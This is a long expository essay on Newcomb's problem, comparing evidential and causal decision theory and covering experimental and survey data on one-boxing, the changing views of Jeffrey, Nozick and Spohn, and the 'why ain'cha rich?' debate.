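A person who would take one box but would also smoke has to explain the difference. According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, an experimental study, the philosopher Dilip Ninan argued in 2014 that such people never had evidential intuitions at all. They suspect that their choice somehow affects the boxes, and the gene does not prompt the same suspicion. Causal decision theory itself can recommend one-boxing to someone with a small suspicion of this kind. Let c be her probability that her choice really does determine what is in the closed box. One-boxing then beats two-boxing, on the causal calculation, by

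1,000,000c − 1,000.

This is positive if c is above one in a thousand. Many people facing a being that has never been wrong might have that much doubt about how it works. Newcomb's remark about not fighting a God-like being suggests a similar attitude, although he did not say he believed in backward causation.

The explanation would remove evidential decision theory's main intuitive support. But the medical cases have a weakness that Nozick noticed in his own example. If the gene works by making people want to smoke, the woman can learn about her genes from her desires before she decides, and her decision may then give her no further evidence. Evidential theorists developed this reply into the tickle defense. If it succeeds, their theory also implies that she should smoke. Medical cases would then no longer count against the theory, but they would also no longer be good parallels to Newcomb's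 problem.

*Rational Decision Theory* (1983), a dissertation on the foundations of the causal view, lists the smoking gene with Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma as the well-known "causal counterexamples" to theories like Jeffrey's. Lewis had argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. In his version, each of two prisoners can take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other does not take the $1,000. If the prisoners think alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's, so the other prisoner plays the predictor's role. Spencer adds that such problems might arise in monetary policy and elections. A voter, for example, may see her decision to vote as evidence that like-minded people will vote too, though she does not influence them.

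### Why causation should matter

Examples like these can show that people care about what their acts cause, but they don't explain why people should. Huw Price and Yang Liu turned this into a dilemma for causal decision theorists, which Spencer sets out. If causation depends partly on the perspective of the person acting, someone who takes one box could count as causing the million to be there, even though the being filled the box yesterday. Causal decision theory would then agree with its rival. If causation is objective, your choice has no effect on the box, but Price and Liu find it mysterious why objective causation should decide what is rational.

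Spencer suggests that the causal theorist can answer without claiming any special link between reason and causation. Suppose a rational person tries to choose the option with the greatest actual value, and an option's actual value is what she would get if she chose it. In Newcomb's problem she knows that two-boxing has $1,000 more actual value than one-boxing, even though she doesn't know the amount for either, so she should expect more actual value from two-boxing. An evidential theorist would probably dispute this definition of actual value, and Spencer leaves open whether anyone can defend it.

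### What ordinary people choose, and why

The earliest large count came from readers of *Scientific American*, where Martin Gardner had discussed the problem in his column. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports 652 replies in 1974, of which 483 (74%) favored taking one box. The readers had seen an argument for each side, so their replies partly show which argument they found more convincing. But people with strong or unusual opinions may have been more likely to write in.

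In 1979 MacCrimmon and Larsson put the problem to 19 people, and all but two took one box. It was unclear whether they understood that their choice could not affect the prediction. In 1992 Tversky and the psychologist Eldar Shafir tried to prevent this misunderstanding by replacing the being with a computer program that used an existing database. Of 40 participants, 65% still took one box. Shafir and Tversky called this quasi-magical thinking, meaning that people act as if they could influence the outcome even though they don't believe they can.

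*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two newer experiments that use a simpler form of Newcomb's problem. A game-show host offers you $1,000. If a machine predicted that you would refuse it, you already have an extra million dollars in your bank account. Refusing the $1,000 is equivalent to one-boxing.

In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people (85%) refused the money. In the second, only 31 of 92 (34%) did, so most were two-boxers. For the second experiment, the experimenters added a sentence explaining that the machine collected its information before the show. They also checked that participants understood all four possible outcomes, whereas in the first they had asked only about the two in which the machine is right. They think the comprehension questions mattered more than the explanation, because Shafir and Tversky had included a similar explanation and still found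 mostly one-boxers.

The experimenters conclude that people take one box mainly because they treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection, and that many switch to two boxes when this assumption is removed. That fits Ninan's explanation. But the extra questions may also have made the machine's mistakes seem more likely than its record of two million correct predictions justified. The participants also came from different recruitment websites, and in both experiments the researchers excluded about 71% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. The results show that changing the wording can turn a large majority for one box into a majority for two, but not which wording reveals what people really think.

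The same study examined the reasoning behind ordinary two-boxing. Jeffrey had seen no real difference between preferring an act as news and preferring it as an act, because the person who acts "makes the news". Causal theorists insist on the difference. James Joyce wrote that a two-boxer can wish for the good news that she turned down the $1,000 and still be right to take it. If ordinary two-boxers reason this way, they would take the $1,000 but hope to learn that they had refused it.

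To test this, the experimenters asked participants to imagine waking up the next morning unable to remember what they had done, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers (92%) preferred to learn that they had taken the $1,000. Only five preferred to learn that they had left it, which would almost certainly have meant they were millionaires. The first experiment had just 15 two-boxers, nine of whom gave the same answer.

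Most ordinary two-boxers therefore do not seem to reach their choice the way Joyce describes. Some may have thought the question was about which choice was sensible, and preferred to learn that they had not been foolish. Even so, the result makes it harder to claim that untrained two-boxers already draw the causal theorist's distinction.

The experimenters also tested whether two-boxers care less about the past in general, since two-boxers argue that whether the million is in the box is already settled. Many people would rather have a pain in their past than in their future, which is called future bias. In the second experiment, similar shares of two-boxers (38%) and one-boxers (42%) showed this bias. People can apparently ignore the past when making a decision while still caring about it in other ways.

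### What philosophers choose

Philosophers lean towards two boxes, but not overwhelmingly. In the first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, about 55% of respondents took a side, and Spencer puts the split among them at roughly 60% for two boxes and 40% for one. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, which cover a much wider group, show that 39% of 1,071 respondents favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

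Because the two groups differ, the overall figures can't show a trend. The surveyors made two fairer comparisons, one between similar departments and the other between the answers that the same people gave in both years:

| | One box | Two boxes | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar departments, 2009 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.3% |
| Similar departments, 2020 | 20.1% | 31.2% | 48.7% |
| Same people, 2009 | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.9% |
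| Same people, 2020 | 21.7% | 33.5% | 44.8% |

Because the figures for "other" include people who skipped the question, the percentages for each side are lower than in the overall results. Among those who answered both surveys, each side lost about 1.5 percentage points, so the surveyors report a net swing of zero.

That zero could include people who switched in opposite directions, but it rules out a large net shift towards either side between 2009 and 2020 among the people who answered both times, despite eleven years of further argument.

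The more important period was earlier, when Gibbard and Harper (1978) and Lewis (1981) published their theories, but no survey of the profession exists from before then. Nozick based his report of an even split on friends and students, and the letters to *Scientific American* came from the general public. We therefore cannot tell from these counts whether philosophers moved towards two boxes because of the new theory. It is just as possible that most of those who now take two boxes would have done so in 1969.

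In 2020, decision theorists favored two boxes by 73% to 21%, and they differed from other philosophers more than specialists in most other areas did. Among the 22 decision theorists from departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009, the split was 73% to 23%. In those departments, only specialists in aesthetics and in ancient Greek and Roman philosophy leaned towards one box, though there were just 14 and 17 of them, respectively.

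Arguments may have persuaded decision theorists to favor taking both boxes, or the field may have attracted people who already did. To find out, someone would have to ask students for their answer when they first meet the problem and keep asking them for years, including those who leave the field.

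## Theorists who changed their minds about Newcomb's problem

The PhilPapers surveys found no net shift in opinion on Newcomb's problem, but they did not collect respondents' reasons. Richard Jeffrey, Robert Nozick and the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn all changed their positions and left some record of their reasons. Jeffrey had the most at stake, because the problem was a counterexample to his own theory.

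### A theory without causes

Jeffrey published *The Logic of Decision* in 1965, four years before Nozick's article. His theory does without causes. As Joyce points out in the biographical essay *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, it also has the advantage that its advice does not depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. With a reliable predictor, Jeffrey's formula, unlike Savage's, favors taking one box whether someone divides the possibilities by what the box contains or by whether the prediction is correct.

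Skyrms writes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) that examples like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the option his formula ranked highest was not always the one to choose. In *Decision*, an undated draft chapter, Jeffrey recalled that he had once accepted two-boxing as the correct answer. But he did not adopt causal decision theory. In the 1983 second edition of his book, he tried to reach the causal theorists' verdict without using causation.

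### Choosing as someone who has already decided

His solution was to choose only among ratifiable options, which are those that still look best once you suppose that you have decided on them. In Joyce's words, you should choose "for the person one expects to be once one has chosen". If several options are ratifiable, you pick the one with the highest evidential value.

Skyrms gives a formal definition. Let each K be a state of the world that your act does not influence. The expected utility of doing B, given the probabilities you would have if you learned that you were going to do A, is

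U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(B, K).

Option A is ratifiable if and only if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every available option B. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose you have decided on one box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Suppose you have decided on both | $100,000 | $101,000 |

In the first row, the chance that the million is there is 90%, and taking both boxes would be worth $1,000 more, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. In the second row, the chance is 10%, and taking both is again better, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey's original rule compared the $900,000 in the first row with the $101,000 in the second, while the new rule first compares the figures within each row.

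### The clone who makes the same slips

Skyrms's definition relies on causal judgment, because someone has to say which states the act does not influence. Jeffrey tried to avoid this by distinguishing between deciding on an act and performing it. A woman who has decided to take one box might still take both, perhaps by wavering at the last moment. Jeffrey assumed that once she knew her decision, her act would give her no further evidence about the contents of the box. Philosophers say that the decision then "screens off" the act from the state. If the assumption holds, we can fill in the table without mentioning causes.

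In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey reported a case, found by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which his ratifiability rule can fail. The case is a prisoner's dilemma between clones. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other leaves the $1,000. The clones resemble each other in their slips, when they fail to carry out a decision, as well as in their decisions.

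Suppose one of two clones decides to take the $1,000. If she carries out her decision, she thinks there is a 1% chance that her clone will leave his. If she slips and leaves the money, she thinks there is an 80% chance that he will slip too. Given her decision, taking the money is worth 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000, and leaving it is worth 0.8 × 1,000,000 = $800,000. Her decision to take the money is therefore not ratifiable by Jeffrey's test. If slips from a decision to leave the money are equally well matched, that decision is ratifiable. The test then recommends leaving the money, which is the choice Jeffrey introduced it to rule out.

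Jeffrey later wrote that ratifiability had "proved to break down in certain cases". Joyce reports that strong criticism of the screening-off assumption forced Jeffrey to give up ratifiability as a solution to Newcomb problems.

In 2007 Joyce argued that Jeffrey's worries had not been compelling, but that valid arguments from ratifiability presuppose causal decision theory anyway. In the clone case, for example, we can conclude that the first clone should take the $1,000 only if we keep her probabilities about the second clone fixed while comparing her two acts, even though her slips are evidence about his. The natural reason to keep them fixed is that she does not influence him. Skyrms adds that anyone who has already identified the states an act does not influence can apply the causal formula directly. Ratifiability is then unnecessary for Jeffrey's purpose, although many causal theorists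 later built it into their own theories.

### Knowing your own motives

Jeffrey's idea owed much to the philosopher Ellery Eells, who developed the tickle defense of evidential decision theory in a 1982 book. The defense works best in cases like the smoking gene, where the evidential values were −79 for smoking and −20 for not smoking. Suppose the gene works by producing a craving, and 80% of people with the craving have the gene, whether or not they smoke. A woman notices she has the craving. Smoking is still worth −79 to her, but not smoking is now worth 0.8 × (−100) = −80, so smoking is the better choice under evidential decision theory, as it is under causal decision theory.

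The craving, T, has screened off her act, A, from the state, S:

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T).

People do not always feel a craving or a tickle, so Eells relied instead on an agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which he thought every sophisticated agent would have. Huttegger (2023) explains the argument in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. If a choice is correlated with the contents of a box it doesn't influence, the choice and the contents should have a common cause. Eells assumed that this cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If she knows what she believes and wants, she already has all the evidence that the act could give her. Evidential and causal decision theory should then both recommend taking both boxes.

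The defense fails if people do not know their own motives or if the common cause can bypass their reasoning, as it does when both clones slip. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, pointed out that even if reflection always made acts and states independent, Eells's conclusion would follow only where the right act is dominant. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the better choice whatever probability the woman ends up giving to the million. Where no act dominates, the answer depends on the probabilities she has after reflecting.

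Skyrms's example of a "nice demon" shows how far apart the theories can remain. The demon never makes a mistake, and rewards you if you do what it predicted:

| | Demon predicted the first act | Demon predicted the second act |
|---|---|---|
| First act | 1 | 0 |
| Second act | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a demon has predicted which of two acts you will choose. The first act pays 1 if the demon predicted it, the second pays 2 if the demon predicted it, and either pays nothing if the prediction was wrong. If you start out 90% sure that the demon predicted the first act, the causal values of the two acts are 0.9 and 0.2. The evidential values are 1 and 2, because you are certain that the demon predicted whatever you do. Further deliberation can't weaken that certainty, since if you gave a mistaken prediction zero probability now but expected to raise it later, a bookmaker could arrange a sure loss for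 you. So if you settle on the first act, the causal values become 1 and 0 while the evidential values remain 1 and 2, and the two theories still disagree. Skyrms concluded that no coherent model of deliberation with smoothly changing probabilities can make them agree in every case.

### How deliberation might end

Eells and Jeffrey took it for granted that the correlation in Newcomb's problem would be gone by the end of deliberation. Skyrms modeled how a person might get there. As she deliberates, she becomes more confident that she will choose whichever option currently has the higher evidential value. Let d be the chance of the million if she takes one box minus the chance if she takes both. One-boxing is then better by

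1,000,000d − 1,000,

so the options tie when d is 0.001.

Following Eells, Skyrms assumed that d shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice. Suppose she starts undecided, with d at 0.8. One-boxing looks much better, so she leans towards it and d falls. She stops when d reaches 0.001, almost sure that she will take one box, because if she became any surer, two-boxing would look better and she would drift back. In this model she ends up certain of taking both boxes only if she was already close to certain at the start.

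Huttegger asks why an agent should stop deliberating when two options are tied if she could still learn more about her motives. In his model, d keeps shrinking as she reflects, however confident she is about her choice, and stays at zero once it gets there. She may lean towards one box at first, but once d falls below 0.001, two-boxing looks better, and she eventually becomes certain that she will take both boxes.

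Eells had answered Skyrms differently, by adding a growing urge to reach a decision. Huttegger objects that this makes the choice depend on how impatient the person is, and that impatience is not part of evidential decision theory.

Huttegger's model makes the tickle defense coherent, but it assumes that reflection will remove the correlation, which critics of the defense doubt. Huttegger does not claim that the theories always agree. They can still conflict if a person expects not to be fully effective as an agent, for example because she expects her hand to slip.

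### Whether there is anything to decide

In articles published in 1988 and 1993, Jeffrey also recast ratifiability in terms of deliberation and still treated Newcomb problems as decisions. In the draft chapter and in his last book, *Subjective Probability* (2004), he denied that they were decisions.

Jeffrey's argument begins with what it means to see an act as a cause. A student may think that she has a 90% chance of passing an exam if she studies. That figure should stay the same as she becomes more or less inclined to study. Jeffrey called this rigidity, and he thought that a person faces a real decision only if the probabilities of the outcomes given her acts are rigid.

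They are not rigid for a smoker who believes in the gene. In Jeffrey's example, people with the bad version of the gene have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer. For people with the good version, the chances are 50% and 1%. The smoker begins by thinking it 30% likely that she has the bad version:

| | Chance of cancer if she continues | Chance of cancer if she quits |
|---|---|---|
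| At the start | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| If she becomes sure she has the bad version | 20% | 20% |
| If she becomes sure she has the good version | 1% | 1% |

The chances given each act change, while those given each version of the gene stay fixed. Jeffrey concluded that she is not really making up her mind but "trying to discover how it is already made up".

He also complained that Newcomb problems come with too much information. Suppose the predictor is right about 90% of the people who take one box and 90% of those who take both, and that 90% of the people it expects to take both do so. If x is the probability that you will take both, the last figure requires

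0.9x / (0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)) = 0.9,

which is true only if x is one half. The description has fixed the probability of your choice before you have begun to think. Jeffrey compared these problems to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase that always goes up and yet returns to where it began. Each step looks possible, but the whole is not.

Once Jeffrey had ruled out Newcomb problems as genuine decisions, he could return to his 1965 rule for every genuine decision. He still rejected its advice about the gene, because he thought a smoker who believed in the gene would be foolish to quit.

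Joyce rejected this argument too, replying in the 2007 article that a person who is deciding can create evidence about her own act that outweighs any earlier correlation. If the smoker firmly decides to quit, she can be confident that she will, whatever proportion of people with her genes do the same. This reply is more convincing for Newcomb's problem than for smoking, because many smokers have decided to quit and failed, but nearly anyone can take one box or two, as Jeffrey acknowledged.

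### Nozick's divided confidence

Nozick's change was less dramatic. According to Slate, he began as a lukewarm two-boxer, and the decision theorists Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit urged him to "join the millionaires' club" by taking only one box. Schmidtz and Wright report that he already found the case for one box compelling if you know that the predictor is never wrong. They disagree, because a predictor who has no million to give, and tells everyone so, would also never be wrong, since everyone would take both boxes as predicted.

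In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick argued that nobody should have absolute confidence in either dominance reasoning or the evidential calculation. If the open box held only $1, even committed two-boxers would leave it. If it held $900,000, nearly all one-boxers would take it. Someone certain of dominance reasoning would still take the $1, and someone certain of the evidential calculation would still leave the $900,000, at least if the predictor was right more than 95% of the time. Reason's *Evolution in Action*, a review of the book, explains that Nozick therefore gave some weight to each theory.

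A simple way to do this is to multiply an option's evidential value by a weight w and its causal value by 1 − w, and add the two. Let K be the amount in the open box, and suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. One-boxing is better by 800,000 − K on the evidential calculation and worse by K on the causal one. It wins overall if

800,000w > K.

Someone who gives evidential and causal decision theory equal weight takes one box until the open box holds $400,000. With the usual $1,000 in the open box, she takes one box if she gives evidential decision theory a weight above 0.00125. So even someone almost certain of causal decision theory should take one box in the standard problem, because the choice makes a much larger difference to expected winnings under evidential decision theory.

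The shifting verdicts may reflect doubt about the story rather than about principles, as Schmidtz and Wright suggest. Ninan's explanation of one-boxing is similar. A causal decision theorist who thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that her choice influences what is in the box would give up $1 for the million but not $1,000. Her choice would change with the amounts even though she never doubted her theory.

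Slate presents the argument as a claim about how two-boxers and one-boxers in general would behave, and does not say that Nozick's own answer had changed. The argument is good evidence of how he justified his later view, but weaker evidence of what led him to it. He had also been dissatisfied with his discussion of the problem since 1969, so his change of view was smaller than Jeffrey's or Spohn's.

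### Spohn's earlier decision

Spohn developed his own version of causal decision theory in a 1976 dissertation and was "an ardent two-boxer" for decades, but *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) defends taking one box. He explains that he had accepted the usual answer to the complaint that two-boxers end up poor, which is that they can't help it if someone rewards irrationality. A few years before he wrote the article, that answer had begun to sound "self-pitying" and simply wrong to him.

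He did not become an evidential decision theorist. His argument is clearest in the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this now, it seems you can't sincerely intend to drink.

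Spohn answers that you can decide before midnight, and that really deciding includes refusing to reconsider. Your decision then causes the scanner to register the intention and causes you to drink the next day. The $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness, so the best decision is to drink.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. Eells had supposed that an unknown common cause influences both the prediction and the person's decision. Spohn proposes that the decision itself is the common cause of the prediction and the act. If the predictor detects the decision 90% of the time, the familiar expected payoffs of $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both become ordinary causal expectations, with no influence running backward in time.

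Spohn can still hold that a person who desires to smoke should do so if a gene causes both the desire and cancer, because the desire itself does no harm. If the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would avoid having it, and so would not smoke. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem is like the second case.

The difficulty is that you know about the offer in the toxin puzzle before midnight, but in Newcomb's problem you may first hear of the boxes after the predictor has filled them. Spohn replies that a rational person was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. A two-boxer can also ask why a rational person should refuse to reconsider once the boxes are full, the same question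 that McClennen's resolute choosers faced about money pumps.

### An example, a failed repair and a new model

Different kinds of argument moved Jeffrey at different stages. An example persuaded him that his theory could give bad advice. He abandoned ratifiability as a solution because of a technical failure in the clone case. Anyone can check that failure, so this is the change most clearly due to an argument. His last position came from a new account of what deciding involves. That account also let him keep his original theory, so it is harder to tell whether it persuaded him or only gave him what he was looking for.

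Spohn's model raises a similar doubt. He had known for decades about the complaint that two-boxers end up poorer than one-boxers. When he stopped believing the reply to it, he mentioned no new argument that had changed his mind. He had learned from the model how to take one box and remain a causal decision theorist.

Jeffrey and Spohn both came to think that a person facing Newcomb's predictor finds out what she was already going to do. Jeffrey inferred that she has no decision to make, while Spohn inferred that she made her decision before the predictor filled the box.

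## The "why ain'cha rich?" argument and its stalemate

Spohn had relied for decades on the usual answer to the complaint that two-boxers end up poor. Since the 1970s, one-boxers have asked why two-boxers ain't rich if they're so smart. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this probably the most popular argument for taking one box.

### From riches to rationality

The argument has four steps:

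1. On average, people who take one box end up with more money than people who take both.
2. Anyone facing the problem can foresee this.
3. A rational way of choosing does not foreseeably leave people worse off than another way.
4. So taking both boxes is not rational.

Both sides accept the first two steps. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. The third step is harder to assess because "worse off" needs explaining. In the 2019 article *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells points out that it can't simply mean having a lower average payoff given the choice, because the step would then restate evidential decision theory, which two-boxers already reject. Wells prefers to treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which concludes that one-boxers are richer because they choose rationally and two-boxers don't.

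Gibbard and Harper gave a different explanation in 1978. If a good predictor rewards people for being irrational, they wrote, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Two-boxers are poor because their closed box was already empty when they chose, so neither choice could have won them the million.

They also described a version in which both boxes are transparent. A man sees $1 million in one box and $1,000 in the other, and takes only the million. Evidential and causal theorists agree that he should take both, since he can see what they contain. But the predictor leaves the million only for people it expects to take just that box, so people like him end up richer than evidential theorists. An evidential theorist therefore can't claim that greater wealth always proves better choices.

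### Lewis's impossible predictor

David Lewis, a two-boxer, agreed with Gibbard and Harper's reply. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), he asked whether one-boxers had to agree with it too. If they did, the reply should work whichever theory of rationality was correct. A predictor should then be able to reward what evidential decision theory calls irrational, with everyone knowing this in advance.

Lewis tried to describe such a predictor. It announces that it will leave the million if and only if it expects you to make the choice that evidential decision theory calls irrational, whichever that is. If the theory calls neither choice irrational, it leaves nothing. You are almost certain that it has predicted your choice correctly.

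Let a be the probability of the million if you take one box, and b the probability if you take both. On the evidential calculation, one-boxing is better if a is greater than b + 0.001. There are three possibilities:

| Suppose that | The irrational choice is | The predictor's policy then makes |
|---|---|---|
| a < b + 0.001 | One box | a close to 1 and b close to 0 |
| a = b + 0.001 | Neither | a and b both 0 |
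| a > b + 0.001 | Both boxes | a close to 0 and b close to 1 |

Every row contains a contradiction. In the first row, one-boxing is irrational only if it is not much better evidence of getting the million than two-boxing is. But if one-boxing is irrational, the predictor rewards it, which makes it excellent evidence of getting the million. Lewis concluded that this predictor is impossible.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem can reward people for violating causal decision theory even when they know that one-boxers get the million, because the theory still recommends two-boxing. Evidential decision theory recommends whichever choice goes with the million, as long as the million outweighs everything else. A predictor could therefore reward people for violating evidential decision theory only if they didn't know beforehand which choice went with the million. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem do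 know, so they can't say they were surprised to miss out on it.

Someone suggested to Lewis that an evidential theorist facing the new predictor might be certain of choosing rationally, conclude that the million was not there, and take both boxes. One-boxing would then have probability zero, which would leave *a* undefined and block the proof. Lewis replied that a person who is still deliberating can't already be certain what they will do.

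Lewis regretted the result. Two-boxers could consistently go on thinking that the one-boxers' millions proved nothing, and one-boxers could consistently disagree. "So it's a standoff," he wrote. His proof does not favor one-boxers, because it depends on judging choices by how good they are as news. Evidential theorists aim to maximize that measure, so they can't foreseeably do badly by it.

### A bet on the Yankees

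Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, tried to break the standoff with a case in which evidential theorists are the poor ones. Two baseball teams, the Yankees and the Red Sox, play a long series of games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Mary has to bet on one team before each game. A perfect predictor of the games and of her choices first tells her whether she will win her bet:

| | Told she will win | Told she will lose |
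|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | Gains $1 | Loses $2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | Gains $2 | Loses $1 |

The Red Sox bet is a dollar better in each column, so Mary, an evidential theorist, always makes it. But the Red Sox win only one game in ten, so she loses an average of 70 cents a game (0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70). According to Arntzenius, a causal theorist would still give the Yankees a 90% chance, bet on them every time, and gain an average of 70 cents a game.

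Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, drew on the philosopher Michael Dummett's work on belief in backward causation to object that the example is subtly incoherent. They also objected that Arntzenius had averaged over the wrong set of acts. For example, over 100 games, Mary, who always bets on the Red Sox, hears 90 times that she will lose her next bet, while someone who always bets on the Yankees hears this only ten times. Among bettors who have heard the same announcement, those who back the Red Sox always do a dollar better. So when Mary chooses, she does not expect her bet to do worse than the other one.

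This defense resembles that of two-boxers, who say that among people with the same amount in the closed box, those who take both boxes always get $1,000 more.

Wells found a different problem with the example. Arntzenius had assumed, in a note, that the causal theorist has no beliefs about which bet she will make. Suppose instead she expects to bet on the Yankees and hears that she will lose the bet. She can infer that the Red Sox will probably win, which makes them the better bet. So a causal theorist who understands herself can't count on always backing the Yankees, or on making 70 cents a game.

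### The same coin for everyone

Wells defends Gibbard and Harper's reply by distinguishing between doing well because of your opportunities and doing well because of your decisions. In one hypothetical case, an observer fills the closed box according to eye color. Blue-eyed people usually find $1 million there, and everyone else usually finds nothing. If a blue-eyed woman takes one box every month and a green-eyed woman takes both, the blue-eyed woman gets rich, although she gives up $1,000 a month. Wells argues that a feature of the brain could have the same role in Newcomb's problem as blue eyes have here.

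An evidential theorist can answer that people already know the color of their eyes, so their choice gives them no new evidence about the box. Wells agrees that evidential decision theory recommends two-boxing in the eye-color case. He uses the case only to show that one group can end up richer without choosing better.

Wells then constructed a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities:

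1. A fair coin determines what is in a box. Heads means a check for $6,000, and tails means a bill for $4,000.
2. A predictor forecasts whether you will pay $3,000 for the box or take it for free.
3. The predictor turns a light on if the box holds the check and it expects you to take it for free. It turns the light off if the box holds the bill and it expects you to pay. In the other two cases, it tosses another coin to decide.
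4. You can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

Nobody would normally pay for a box that they can have for free. But suppose that the predictor is never wrong, and the light is on. If you pay, the box must contain the check, because the light would be off if it contained the bill. If you take the box for free, there is only a two in three chance of the check. When the light is off, paying leaves a one in three chance of the check, and taking the box for free leaves none. The evidential values are:

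| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

An evidential theorist who looks at the light will therefore pay $3,000 whatever it shows. Beforehand, she wants to avoid this, because without information from the light, paying is worth ½ × 3,000 − ½ × 7,000 = −$2,000, and taking the box for free is worth ½ × 6,000 − ½ × 4,000 = $1,000. So she gives up $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

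The woman with Ellsberg's urn also paid to avoid information because she foresaw that it would change her choice. Both women could keep their money if they could bind themselves to a plan. Wells replies that the causal theorist does better even though she can't bind herself either, so the inability to do so doesn't explain the difference.

Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells had not described a single decision problem in which his claim was true. Ahmed found four problems that Wells's story could describe, and argued that evidential theorists do at least as well as causal theorists in each. He also offered a case in which causal theorists have the same opportunities as evidential theorists but do worse.

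According to Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Ahmed objects partly because the two people start with different evidence. The evidential theorist expects to pay for the box if she sees the light, while the causal theorist expects to take it for free. Weatherson answers that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different expectations about themselves, and so about what is in the closed box. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original argument is unfair too.

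*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) offers a case with no later decision to protect. A fair coin has determined whether John's captors will free him or torture him. A light flashes in each of two rounds, and his captors erase his memory after the first. Each flash is red with 90% probability if they will torture him and 10% if they will free him. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later flash red too, and he is certain he will make the same choice each time.

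If John doesn't pay, he is 90% sure that his captors will torture him. If he does pay, both flashes may be red, in which case the second is rigged and tells him nothing, and the probability of torture is 90%. Or a green flash may have come first, in which case the green and the red cancel out and the probability is 50%. He can't tell which happened, so his overall probability is somewhere between the two. Evidential decision theory therefore tells him to pay if he dislikes torture enough. Yet the coin selects half of all such captives for torture whether or not they pay, so paying only loses them money. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the result depends on a disputed view of how to reason after memory loss.

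### A prize that changes the winner

Weatherson's own case avoids Ahmed's complaint about different evidence. You see a fair coin land and then announce "up" or "down". A demon that can't see the coin hears your announcement and guesses how the coin landed. It has already predicted, almost without error, what you would announce after heads and after tails. Your payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
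|---|---|---|
| Heads, you say up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, you say down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, you say up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, you say down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "up". If the coin lands tails and the demon expected you to say "up" either way, your announcement gives it no useful information, so it guesses at random. Saying "up" is then worth (40 + 28) ÷ 2 = 34, and saying "down" is worth (0 + 44) ÷ 2 = 22. If the demon instead expected you to say "down" after tails, it takes "up" to mean heads and "down" to mean tails. You then get 40 for "up" and 44 for "down".

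An evidential theorist compares the two outcomes in which the demon has predicted her correctly, 34 and 44, and says "down". The demon can then always tell how the coin landed, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A causal theory developed by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow recommends "up", because 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44. Someone who follows it says "up" every time, so the demon can't tell how the coin landed, and she gets an average of (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127.

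If we replace the prize of 400 with 50, neither person changes what they say, but the causal theorist's average falls to 39.5 and the evidential theorist is now richer. Their averages are equal when the prize is 60. Yet this prize is available only after heads, when the two theories give the same advice. Weatherson concludes that the argument measures which theory it would have been best to adopt from the start, not which choice is best now. He claims only to have shown that supporters of evidential decision theory can't consistently use this argument, not to have refuted the theory.

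### Which people to compare

Comparing people's wealth can show who chose better only if they faced the same choice. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post about a 2014 book by Ahmed, locates the dispute in what counts as the same choice. For Ahmed, people face the same choice if they have the same information when they choose. For Schwarz, all the relevant facts outside their control must also be the same. The two standards give opposite results, with the averages worked out from the earlier figures:

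| | Same information | Same facts outside their control |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-boxers average $799,000 more | Two-boxers get $1,000 more |
| The baseball bets | Red Sox bettors do $1 better | Yankees bettors average $1.40 more |

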